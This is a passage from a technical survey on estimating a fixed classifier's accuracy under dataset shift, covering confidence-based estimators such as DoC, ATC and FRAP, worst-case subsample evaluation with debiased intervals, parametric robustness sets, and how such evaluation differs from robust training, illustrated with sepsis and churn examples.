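DoC cancels out any overconfidence that is equally large at both sites. Suppose F's average confidence is 96% on easy patients and 86% on hard ones, so that it is 94% at the source and 90% at the target. Using average confidence as the estimate gives 90%, while DoC subtracts the four-point drop in confidence from the source accuracy of 90% and gives 86%. The true accuracy at the target is 80%. DoC's estimate is still too high because F is overconfident by one point on easy patients and by 16 on hard ones, and the target has a larger share of hard ones.

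Guillory and colleagues tested such estimates on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The held-out accuracy of 12 networks was on average 23 points higher than their accuracy on natural shifts, such as sketches and newly collected photographs. The best version of their method was a regression that used DoC to predict the drop in accuracy. They fitted it on artificially altered images with known labels, and it cut the prediction error on natural shifts by 46%.

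Another approach uses regression to predict accuracy from the distance between source and target features, including how well a classifier can tell the two apart. On natural shifts, these distances predicted accuracy less well than the model's average confidence did. Domain adaptation methods try to reduce such distances, so a quantity can be a reasonable target for training and still be a poor predictor of the trained model's accuracy.

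### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, counts low-confidence cases instead of averaging. It gives each case a score s(f(x)), which can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy of the output, which is highest when one label has nearly all the probability. Using labelled source cases, the developer picks a threshold t so that

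share of source cases with s(f(x)) < t = source error rate,

and then estimates the error on the target as

share of target cases with s(f(x)) < t.

For example, if F is 90% accurate on 1,000 held-out source patients, it is wrong on 100 of them, and the developer sets the threshold so that exactly 100 patients fall below it. If 180 of 1,000 patients at the target hospital fall below the same threshold, the estimated error is 18% and the estimated accuracy is 82%.

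The 100 source patients below the threshold need not be the 100 whom F got wrong. F may be right on some of them and wrong on some patients above the threshold, as long as the two numbers are equal. The estimate is exact at the target only if the same balance holds there:

share of cases wrong but above t = share of cases right but below t.

Suppose 6% of easy patients and 26% of hard ones fall below the threshold. That makes 48 + 52 = 100 patients at the source and 24 + 156 = 180 at the target. The estimated accuracy at the target is therefore 82%, but F's true accuracy there is 80%, so a hospital that requires 81% would wrongly keep using F. F's error rates are 5% on easy patients and 30% on hard ones, so slightly too many easy patients and too few hard ones fall below the threshold. These errors cancel at the source but not at the target, where a larger share of patients are hard. If the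 shares below the threshold matched F's error rates in each group, the estimate would be right for every mix of easy and hard patients.

The error can be much larger if F is confident when it is wrong. Suppose 12% of easy patients and only 2% of hard ones fall below the threshold, again a total of 100 at the source. At the target the total is 48 + 12 = 60, so ATC's estimate is 94%, four points higher than at the source, even though the true accuracy has fallen by ten points.

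Garg and colleagues prove that the threshold still works on the target in a simple simulated case. One feature always indicates the correct label. The other is spurious and usually agrees with the label, but how often it agrees changes between source and target. A linear classifier uses both features and makes mistakes only when the spurious one indicates the wrong label. Only these cases fall below the threshold, and the share of them that does equals the share the classifier gets wrong. If these cases become more common, mistakes and low-confidence cases therefore increase together. The proof assumes that the reliable feature keeps the same range of values for each label. If that range narrows on the target, leaving fewer clear-cut cases, ATC can overestimate accuracy. No method of this kind, including ATC, can be guaranteed to work for all shifts.

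Garg and colleagues kept each model fixed, varied the target dataset, and used target labels only to check the estimates. The figures below are average gaps between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The ATC column uses negative entropy, and importance weighting uses the model's confidence alone.

| Data and shift | Importance weighting | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
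|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 11.1 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new kinds | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its errors in the last two rows are too large for most practical purposes. Those tests used the same classes as training but new kinds of object within each class. A hospital faces a similar problem when a known disease appears in a type of patient missing from the training data.

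### Shifts where most methods fail

*ODP-Bench* (October 2025) is the largest comparison so far, covering ten estimation methods, 29 target datasets and 1,444 trained models. It uses rank correlation to measure how well each method's scores rank the models by true accuracy on each dataset. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relationship and −1 means a fully reversed ranking. *ODP-Bench* counts a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7.

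| Target dataset | What changes | ATC | DoC | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption of small photographs | 0.95 | 0.88 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 0.96 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Camelyon-17 | Tissue images from other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.51 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.83 | 1 |
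| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of sick women only | 0.05 | −0.75 | 1 |

Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often. They did worst on the last three datasets, where the target was the group that broke a spurious correlation in the training data. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models were too confident on these groups. Models trained on the celebrity photographs learn to associate blond hair with women, so they tend to confidently label blond men as not blond. F's accuracy fell while ATC's estimate rose in this same situation.

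The most extreme result, a correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds for confidence optimal transport (COT), has a different explanation. COT compares the mix of labels that a model predicts on the target with the true mix at the source, and treats a large difference as a sign of errors. The target contained only waterbirds, while the source had both kinds of bird, so a model that correctly labelled every target image a waterbird would get a bad score. Yu and colleagues note that COT assumes only a small change in how common each label is, so this was arguably not a fair test of COT. However, a hospital without labels may not know when its own data violate that assumption.

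To check whether narrow groups were themselves the problem, Yu and colleagues split a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches into its seven categories and tested five methods on each. These groups were also narrow but had no strong spurious correlation. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every category, which supports their view that spurious correlations play a key part in the failures. Spurious correlations cannot be the whole explanation, since no method was effective on the wildlife cameras either.

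### A second opinion from a foundation model

Confidence methods depend on the very model whose reliability is in doubt. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a second opinion from a broadly pretrained model such as CLIP. Their method, FRAP, has three steps:

1. It runs both models on the unlabelled target images. CLIP's raw outputs are almost equal across labels, so FRAP rescales them with a single temperature, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the first model's outputs.
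2. It averages the two models' probabilities for each image, with more weight on the more confident model.
3. It scores each image by how well the first model's probabilities match this average, then applies a threshold fitted on source data, as ATC does.

Suppose there are two possible labels and the first model gives one of them a probability of 90%. If CLIP gives the same label 70%, the average is 81% and the score is 0.75. If CLIP gives it only 30%, the average is 64% and the score is 0.61. ATC would treat the two images alike because the first model's confidence is the same for both, whereas FRAP's lower score marks the second as more doubtful.

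Across 18 groups of tests, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 12.7 for DoC. The best earlier method, a variant of COT, averaged 6.7. FRAP was the most accurate in six of the 18 groups. Treating CLIP's outputs as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points, so combining the models worked better than using CLIP alone. But replacing CLIP's outputs with random ones gave an error of only 8.1, slightly better than ATC. The information in CLIP's outputs therefore accounts for only about 1.6 points of improvement. The method also depends on how well CLIP works on the target data. On handwritten digits, FRAP's error was 12.4 points, while DoC's was 2.0.

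That last result is the opposite of an earlier one. Garg and colleagues had found errors of 14.6 points for DoC and 3.5 for ATC on digits, whereas ATC's error in the FRAP experiments was 13.8. The two studies used different networks, and the later one included versions saved partway through training. Evidently, an estimator's performance on one model does not reliably predict its performance on another, even for the same kind of data.

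FRAP's averaged predictions could serve as a new classifier, which might be more accurate than the first model. FRAP uses them only to estimate the first model's accuracy and leaves that model's predictions unchanged.

### Estimating more than accuracy

Accuracy can be a poor measure for an uncommon disease. If 11% of patients have sepsis, a model that never flags anyone is 89% accurate. A hospital would rather know the model's sensitivity (the share of patients with sepsis that it flags) and its precision (the share of flagged patients who have sepsis).

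Calibrated probabilities can provide estimates of precision, sensitivity and accuracy. Suppose a model flags 150 of 1,000 target patients, and its calibrated probabilities of disease average 60% for those patients and 2% for the other 850. The expected number of sick patients is 90 among the flagged and 17 among the rest, so the estimated precision is 60%, the estimated sensitivity is 90/107 = 84% and the estimated accuracy is (90 + 833)/1,000 = 92.3%.

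Moreo proves that, for classifiers with two labels, a perfect solution to any one of three problems yields perfect solutions to the other two. The problems are calibrating a model on the target, estimating how common the disease is there, and estimating the model's accuracy. For example, someone who could always find the share of sick patients in a group could do so separately for the flagged and unflagged patients, then use the sum above to get the model's accuracy. The proof concerns perfect solutions, and real methods have to make assumptions about the shift.

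Moreo's calibration experiments show how much those assumptions matter. Moreo simulated covariate shift by mixing reviews from one website into reviews from another in varying proportions, with three language models as classifiers. Two calibration methods designed for covariate shift did no better overall than ordinary calibration on source data, while an adapted version of DoC was among the best. Moreo then simulated label shift by varying the share of positive cases in ten tabular datasets. Under label shift, the calibration methods from earlier work clearly beat ordinary source calibration, and the one designed for label shift did especially well. The adapted accuracy estimators, including DoC, did worse than these calibration methods.

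MOVAL, a tool from October 2026, is meant for data in which some classes are rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single calibration for all classes can be right on average while leaving the model overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. MOVAL therefore fits a separate correction for each class, so that confidence matches performance within each class on the source data. It also combines several measures of confidence. It estimates sensitivity, precision and other measures from the corrected probabilities, including for image segmentation, where the model labels every pixel of a scan.

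Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks in 6,572 test settings. Compared with the best earlier methods, it reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks (for example, from 10 points to 5.7) and by more than half on segmentation. The tests focused on changes in how images were acquired, such as different scanners, so the results may not hold when a spurious correlation breaks down. Once the developer has fitted MOVAL's corrections, the target hospital can use them without the source hospital's patient data, which importance weighting requires.

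### When customers change and when the data break

The source of a shift can determine which estimator works. In October 2026, Leest and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will stop paying. They created three shifts. In the first, less active users became more common. In the second, the data pipeline failed to join a random half of users to their listening records, so those users appeared to have no activity. The third combined the two. For each shift, they compared two estimates of the model's F1 score with a baseline that assumed no change. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into a number from 0 to 1.

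| Average error in estimated F1 | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users become less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data join fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting worked almost perfectly when behaviour changed. There were more inactive users, but they were as likely to leave as before, so giving inactive users more weight in the labelled data was correct. After the join failed, many users with zero recorded activity were still listening as usual. Importance weighting treated them as inactive and therefore likely to leave, which made its estimate worse than assuming no change.

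Optimal transport matches current records to labelled reference records so that the total change in features is as small as possible, then assigns the reference labels to the current records. This suits a failed join, which changes users' recorded features but not whether they will leave. When users actually become less active, more of them leave, and the old labels are no longer accurate.

When both changes happened at once, neither method beat the baseline. Leest and colleagues therefore combine two corrections. They first reproduce the fault on the labelled data, for example by blanking the same columns at the same rate. They then weight the labelled users to match the current population, using only columns that the fault did not affect. In tests with missing data on the churn dataset, the average error in estimated F1 was 0.07 with both corrections, 0.10 with importance weighting, 0.16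 with optimal transport and 0.11 with no correction. The combination was usually the best across datasets, though for F1 on loan defaults it did slightly worse than assuming no change. The researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main tests, specified exactly which had occurred, whereas an engineering team would have to find the faults first.

If the estimated performance is too low, the team can fall back on another system and warn the people who use the predictions. To choose what to repair, the team also needs to estimate how the same model would perform on the current population with one fault fixed. The difference between the two estimates is the expected gain from that repair.

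Leest and colleagues followed a churn model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults. Labels arrived only after 37 days. In week 6, the join to the user profiles failed for many users, but fixing it would have gained little. The most valuable repair was to a table that translated payment codes. In week 9, the method identified the best repair, which was to correct the units of some money amounts. Without weighting for the current population, the same repair appeared slightly harmful. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score.

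The estimate also failed to show a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. The drop occurred even without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown. A team relying on the estimate would have had no reason to switch to a fallback or issue a warning that week.

None of these methods changes the model. The same churn classifier kept making predictions throughout the 12 weeks, whatever the estimates were. Falling back replaces it with another system, and a repair changes the data it receives. A team that wants a better model has to retrain it. The team then needs a new estimate, because a threshold or correction fitted to the old model's confidence does not apply to the new one.

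## How a fixed model's worst case is estimated

Worst-case evaluation uses labelled source data to estimate the highest risk a finished model would have over an uncertainty set U. It needs no target records. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) uses the same kind of set, but to search for a model.

| | Robust training | Worst-case evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | min_f max_{Q in U} R_Q(f) | max_{Q in U} R_Q(f) |
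| Starting point | Data and U | Data, U and a finished model f |
| Result | A model | A number, ideally with an interval |

The finished model may come from another company. If U contains every mixture of easy and hard patients, robust training returns G, but an evaluator who has to assess F reports F's maximum error of 30%, whether or not G exists.

When the evaluator knows the groups and the model's error in each, it is simple to calculate how a new mixture of groups changes the overall error. The share of hard patients is 40 percentage points higher at the target hospital than at the source. F's error is 25 points higher on hard patients than on easy ones, so its overall error rises by 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. G's error is 8 points higher on hard patients, so its overall error rises by 3.2 points. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation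 Shift* (2026) proves that, for any number of groups, the size of the shift and the range of the group risks limit the change in overall risk. But often nobody has listed the groups that matter.

### The worst subsample

Subbaswamy and colleagues let the data show where a model does badly. In their main example, a diagnostic model relies on a laboratory test, and the evaluator wants to know what would happen if doctors ordered that test differently for the same kinds of patient. The evaluator sorts the variables into three sets:

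- The immutable variables Z keep their distribution. Here they are the patients' demographics and whether they have the disease.
- The mutable variables W may change in frequency for given values of Z. Here W is whether the doctor ordered the test.
- The remaining variables V, such as the test result, depend on W and Z in the same way as before.

The source distribution is P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(V | W, Z), and the evaluator replaces only P(W | Z). If Z is empty and W contains all the inputs, this is covariate shift.

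The evaluator also chooses a size, 1 − α, for the worst subsample. This is the part of the population, of that size, with the highest expected loss. Its definition is

R_α = max_h E_P[ h(W, Z) μ(W, Z) ] / (1 − α), subject to E_P[ h(W, Z) | Z ] = 1 − α.

Here μ(W, Z) is the model's average loss on patients with those values, and h(W, Z), between 0 and 1, is the share of those patients included in the subsample. The constraint keeps the distribution of Z the same as in the full population. Because h depends only on W and Z, the evaluator cannot pick out the model's mistakes. Otherwise, the evaluator could choose only the 10% of source patients F gets wrong, and the accuracy would be zero, which would not help predict F's accuracy at any real hospital.

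Suppose W records whether a patient is easy or hard, and Z is empty. The worst half of the source population contains all the hard patients, who are 20% of the population, and enough easy patients to supply the other 30%. F's error in this half is (0.2 × 30% + 0.3 × 5%)/0.5 = 15%. In the worst third, 60% of patients are hard and the error is 20%, the same as at the target hospital. In the worst fifth, every patient is hard and the error is 30%. A subsample of size 1 − α can make any kind of patient at most 1/(1 − α) times as common, so choosing its size means choosing an uncertainty set.

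Holding Z fixed can change the worst case considerably. For one real diagnostic model, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that under covariate shift, the 60% of patients on whom the model performed worst differed substantially in age from patients in the full data. When only test ordering could change, the worst 60% had the same age distribution as the full data.

### From a plug-in estimate to a confidence interval

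There are far too many possible subsamples to try one by one. The dual form of the problem replaces the search with a cutoff:

R_α = E_P[ η(Z) + max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0)/(1 − α) ].

η(Z) is the cutoff in expected loss that separates the worst 1 − α share of patients with a given Z from the rest. The worst subsample consists of the patients above the cutoff, plus some at the cutoff if there are ties. For F's worst half, the cutoff is 5% and the formula gives 5% + 0.2 × (30% − 5%)/0.5 = 15%, as before.

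The evaluator has to estimate both μ and η. To compute a plug-in estimate, they fit a machine-learning model to predict the loss from W and Z, use it to find the cutoff, and put the predictions and the cutoff into the formula. Flexible machine-learning methods smooth their predictions and converge slowly, and their errors carry over into the estimate. Suppose smoothing changes the predicted error from 30% to 25% on hard patients and from 5% to 6.25% on easy ones. The overall average is still 10%, but the plug-in estimate for the worst half is 6.25% + 0.2 × 18.75%/0.5 = 13.75%, which is too low.

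Subbaswamy and colleagues correct this with a debiased estimator. They split the evaluation patients into several folds, fit μ and η on all but one, and use those fits to select the worst patients in the fold left out. They then add the average of

h × (actual loss − predicted loss)/(1 − α)

over the patients in that fold. In the example, the actual error is 5 points above the prediction for hard patients and 1.25 points below it for easy ones. The correction is (0.2 × 5 − 0.3 × 1.25)/0.5 = 1.25 points, which brings the estimate back to 15%. It works here because the fitted model selected the right patients, although it misjudged their losses. If it had ranked hard patients as safer than easy ones, the estimate would have described some other subsample and understated the worst case.

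Under certain conditions, the error of the debiased estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N patients, as fast as if the evaluator had known μ and η. The main condition is that the errors in the fitted μ and η shrink faster than N^(−1/3), which is easier to meet than a 1/√N rate. The estimate is then approximately normal, so a 95% confidence interval is R̂_α ± 1.96 σ̂/√N, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the terms in the average.

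The interval widens as the subsample shrinks, since the worst 10% of 10,000 patients is only 1,000 people. Smoothing can hide a small group with a very high loss, so estimates for tiny subsamples may be too optimistic. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same kind of correction to test for subgroups whose performance has dropped sharply, and recommends it over plug-in estimates because it gives valid tests.

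### Two sepsis models and a change in test ordering

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on models for diagnosing sepsis. Their data covered 278,947 emergency-department encounters over four years at Hospital A, and 2.1% of the encounters involved sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained on the rest. The ordinary model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included whether doctors had ordered each test, a useful clue because doctors are more likely to test patients who look ill.

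A second hospital in the same network, Hospital B, had patients of similar ages and a sepsis rate of 2.8%. The main difference was that its doctors ordered a lactate test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A. In the worst subsamples of Hospital A's patients, the ordering rate rose as the subsample shrank, reaching 23% when the subsample contained 39% of the patients. The researchers therefore expected accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than the estimated accuracy on that subsample.

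The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy there roughly equalled the worst-case estimate, well within the 95% interval. The paper plots these accuracies but does not state the numbers. The method does not guarantee such a close match, because a model can do much better at a real hospital than in the worst case. This was also only one comparison, and the researchers needed Hospital B's ordering rate to know that 39% was the relevant size. Because so few patients have sepsis, a model can also miss many of them and still have high accuracy.

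The same evaluation can compare an ordinary model with a robust one. The researchers trained a second random forest with the same settings, but weighted each training patient by 1/P(test orders | disease, demographics). This makes test orders roughly unrelated to disease in the weighted data, so an order is less useful to the model for predicting sepsis. They then estimated each model's accuracy on its own worst subsamples. The robust model's advantage grew as the subsamples shrank, but was statistically significant only at sizes of 10% or less. Robust training worked as intended, but the evaluation gave no clear reason to prefer the robust model for a change like the one between these two hospitals.

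A regulator could use the results to write a warning label. In the smaller worst subsamples, test orders and sepsis were less closely correlated, which suggests that the ordinary model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. But even doubling the ordering rate reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. The model also outperformed qSOFA, a simple bedside warning score, on all of these subsamples, even though the researchers had chosen them to be hard for the model, not for qSOFA.

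### Bounding the change in one mechanism

It is hard to know which subsample size is realistic. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give a simulated example in which half of patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. For any subsample size below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, because there are enough tested healthy patients to fill the healthy part of the subsample and enough untested sick patients to fill the sick part. No hospital would behave like this, but an evaluator who specifies only the subsample size has no way to rule it out.

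Their alternative describes a shift as a bounded change in one or more causal mechanisms, such as the way doctors decide on tests. If σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the new testing rule is

P_δ(test | patient) = σ(η(patient) + δ).

In this formula, η is the original log-odds that a patient is tested, and δ is the amount added to it. Setting δ = 1 raises testing from 27% to 50% of healthy patients and from 73% to 88% of sick ones. The evaluator limits the size of δ and can use separate values for different kinds of patient. The set of distributions that δ can produce within those limits is called a parametric robustness set.

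Experts can then narrow the set until its worst case is plausible. In the simulation, the model was 75% accurate before any shift. With no limits on δ, its worst-case accuracy was 16%, at an implausible hospital that tests only the healthy. When Thams and colleagues limited how far testing of the sick could change relative to testing of the healthy, the worst case rose to 50%, at a hospital that tests nobody. They then applied the same change to all patients and let the overall testing rate fall by at most 20 points, from 50% to 30%, which raised the worst case to 69%. The model never changed, so the difference between 16% and 69% came entirely from the choice of set.

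To find the worst δ, the evaluator could reweight the source data for each candidate, as in importance weighting. But large weights make the estimates noisy, and the search can be very hard when δ has many components. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near the source distribution by a quadratic:

R_δ(f) ≈ R_0(f) + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ.

The vector g and the matrix H describe how the loss starts to change as δ moves away from zero. The evaluator can estimate both from source data, without importance weights. For one mechanism with a single δ, g is the average covariance between the loss and the shifting variable among otherwise similar patients. For example, if the model makes more mistakes on patients who had a test, more testing raises the loss. Efficient algorithms can maximize a quadratic within a limit on the length of δ.

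For model F, the approximation is close when the shift is small and gets worse as the shift grows. Let δ be the change in the log-odds that a patient is hard. At the source, g = 0.04 and H = 0.024, so δ = 1 gives an estimated error of 10% + 4% + 1.2% = 15.2%, against a true error of 15.1%. The target hospital is at δ ≈ 1.79, where the estimate is 21.0% and the true error is 20%. At δ = 4 the estimate is 45%, although F's error cannot exceed 30% under any mixture. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error that depends on the square of the shift's size and on how much the relevant covariances change as the distribution shifts.

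They tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. An image generator trained on celebrity photographs made the pictures, so they could create new data under any shift and check the estimates. The shifts varied 31 components of δ, with a total length of at most 2, to change how often attributes such as baldness, lipstick and glasses occurred in different kinds of people. Over 100 repetitions, the shifts found with the quadratic reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In a typical case, baldness among older women rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and lipstick among young women fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. That shift reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length.

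The researchers also compared ways of finding a harmful shift and of estimating accuracy under it.

| Method used to find the shift | Method used to estimate accuracy | Length up to 2: estimated / true | Length up to 10: estimated / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Quadratic | 86.3% / 87.4% | 46.6% / 64.8% |
| Quadratic | Importance weighting | 86.3% / 87.4% | 62.5% / 64.8% |
| Importance weighting | Importance weighting | 82.1% / 88.9% | 13.0% / 59.6% |

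Using importance weighting both to search for the worst shift and to estimate accuracy under it greatly exaggerated the damage. The search favours shifts whose accuracy is underestimated because of noise, and the same low estimate then becomes the result. Estimating accuracy with a different method from the one used in the search kept the error to about two points. However, 62.5% is only an estimate for the shift that the quadratic found. Importance weighting found a more harmful shift, with a true accuracy of 59.6%, so the worst case over the whole set was at most 59.6%.

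### Why the worst-case loss from training is not an estimate

Robust training also computes a worst-case loss, because it works on the inner maximum throughout. The final value tends to understate the model's worst-case loss on new data, because training chose the model to make that value low on the training data. Suppose a developer compares ten models on the same 100 hard patients, and each model's true error is 20%. Each measured error has a standard error of four points. If the chance errors are independent, the lowest of the ten will be about 14% on average, but the model the developer keeps will still have a true error of 20%. Training a neural network searches over far more than ten candidates, so the understatement can be larger.

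A developer who uses validation data to make choices needs a separate test set to estimate the final model's worst-group accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows the common practice of choosing settings and stopping points by the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The winning validation score is likely to be too high because it was selected for being the highest.

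Training may also minimize only an upper bound on the worst-case risk. Lowering the bound can be enough to find a good model, because the true risk cannot exceed it, but the bound does not show how much lower the true risk is. Training usually replaces the error rate with a smoother loss, such as −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label. With two labels, the loss for a wrong answer is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A worst-case average loss of 0.45 therefore shows only that the worst-case error is at most 0.45/0.69 = 65%, when it could easily be 20%. Even that limit holds only for the training patients, and the error on new patients may exceed it.

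Finally, the training algorithm gives no margin of error for the number it returns. The intervals of Subbaswamy and colleagues do not apply to that number, because they were derived for a fixed model and a fresh sample of evaluation patients. To get an interval, a developer has to freeze the model after training and run the evaluation on patients whose data were not used to build it. The sepsis study did this for both the ordinary and the robust model, using 10,000 held-out patients.

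According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), existing theoretical guarantees for models trained with DRO cover either performance without a shift or the worst case over the set. The paper instead derives upper bounds on the excess loss in the actual target environment.

### Whether the worst case could happen

The main objection to worst-case evaluation is that the worst-case distribution may not occur in practice. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, says that researchers choose uncertainty sets mainly for mathematical convenience. For a robust model trained on California census data, the worst-case distribution did not match the data from other states.

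The set can be too narrow as well as too wide. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 172 pairs of source and target distributions from eight tabular datasets and found that the most common shift was in the probability of the label given the inputs. An evaluation that lets only the inputs change would miss such shifts and could make a fragile model look safe.

A worst-case figure also does not carry over from one set to another. In the 2025 study of hierarchical ambiguity sets, the PDE method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the study's proposed method on the original Waterbirds test, but PDE's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the mix of species within the smallest group changed. The usual worst-group test and the figures for F and G all assume that the makeup of each group stays the same.

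Evaluators can exclude some implausible cases by using what they know about the direction of the shift. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, assume that the ratio of target to source frequency rises steadily along some ordering. For example, a hospital might expect older patients to become more common. The worst case then can't consist mostly of patients in their forties, even if the model does badly on them. If the assumption is right, the estimate is less pessimistic but still safe.

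Another approach is to fix the acceptable loss and find how large a shift would cause it. If a hospital requires 81% accuracy, F falls to that level when 56% of patients are hard, as in the worst 36% of the source population. G falls to it only when 87.5% are hard, as in the worst 23%. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses this threshold size as a certificate of robustness. Its subpopulations can depend on continuous attributes, such as age, and on any combination of attributes, so the evaluator need not list the groups in advance. The training counterpart, *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, controls the worst case over all subpopulations of a given size and returns a new model.

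In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024), Blanchet, Cui and colleagues look for the smallest change to the data that would raise the risk to a chosen level. The change can alter the records themselves as well as their frequencies, so the method also covers corrupted data. Yu and colleagues consider such measures more intuitive, because an engineer can more easily decide how much error is tolerable than how large an uncertainty set should be. Someone still has to judge whether a shift as large as the one found is likely.

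Even the best possible model may have a poor worst case. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient subpopulations, notes that the best achievable performance differs between groups. If no model could exceed 80% accuracy on hard patients, G's worst-case accuracy of 80% would be as good as possible. The study's estimates were also imprecise for small groups with few events, and these groups often determine the worst case.

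Like importance weighting, a worst-case evaluation that reweights the source data cannot assess events that never occur in those data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using emergency-department records to evaluate a model for intensive care, where some events occur that cannot occur in an emergency department. Sets of distributions based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far records must move to turn one distribution into another, can include unseen records. But according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026), relaxed versions of these sets can contain many invalid distributions, which make robust training too conservative. Those invalid distributions would also make a worst-case estimate too pessimistic.

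When the shift is in a direction absent from the training data, the worst-case risk may not be identifiable. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies this situation. In its experiments on gene data, two robust methods did best when the test shifts were only in directions seen in training. When some directions were new, both did worse than ordinary least squares.

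### Fairness gaps and prediction sets

Recent work applies the same maximum to measures other than average loss. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) takes a trained model and reweights its test set so that one demographic group makes up 0% and then 100% of the population. It measures fairness in each case and reports the larger departure from the desired value. The method requires no retraining or new data, although a population made up entirely of one group is an extreme case.

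*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) estimates the worst value of a fairness measure over all distributions within a small Wasserstein distance of the data. In one test, the researchers drew 1,000 records from a credit dataset, trained a classifier on them, and compared this worst-case value with the true value on the full dataset. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the worst-case value was usually higher than the true value, as a cautious bound should be. Because the records came from that same dataset, the test shows protection against sampling error but doesn't show whether the bound would hold for a different population.

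Some models output a set of labels that should contain the correct one in, say, 90% of cases. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) defines the worst case for such a set as the lowest probability of containing the correct label under any distribution in the uncertainty set. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested five methods that allow for a shift. Each method used 1,000 clean photographs to set the size of its label sets and was then tested on corrupted versions of 49,000 others. Label sets with no allowance for a shift failed at every level of corruption. The most robust method kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels for all three kinds of corruption tested, but stronger corruption eventually exceeded any fixed allowance. A larger allowance would have covered stronger corruption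 but made the label sets larger for every photograph.

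## Why solving one problem does not solve the other

Robustness training and performance estimation often use the same weights, uncertainty sets and unlabelled records, but either can succeed while the other fails or has nothing to add, as four simple cases show.

### Four cases

In the two-hospital example, an analyst correctly estimates that F's accuracy at the target hospital is 80%, but G would be right on 83.2% of the same patients. If the hospital requires 81%, the estimate is a good reason to stop using F, but it does not provide a replacement. The analyst could also estimate G's accuracy and recommend the better model, but only if someone has already trained G.

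The choice can also be right when the numbers are wrong. Suppose the target hospital has a new variant of the disease, which lowers both models' accuracy on hard patients by 15 points. Importance weighting assumes that accuracy within each group has stayed the same, so it still gives 80% for F and 83.2% for G. The true figures are

F: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 55% = 71%

G: 0.4 × 88% + 0.6 × 65% = 74.2%.

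Both estimates are 9 points too high, but G still ranks correctly above F because the two errors are equal. A hospital that requires 81%, however, would start using G believing it met the standard, when it falls almost seven points short. The ranking is also correct partly by luck. If the variant had lowered G's score on hard patients by 21 points and F's by only 15, F would have been slightly ahead, at 71% against 70.6%.

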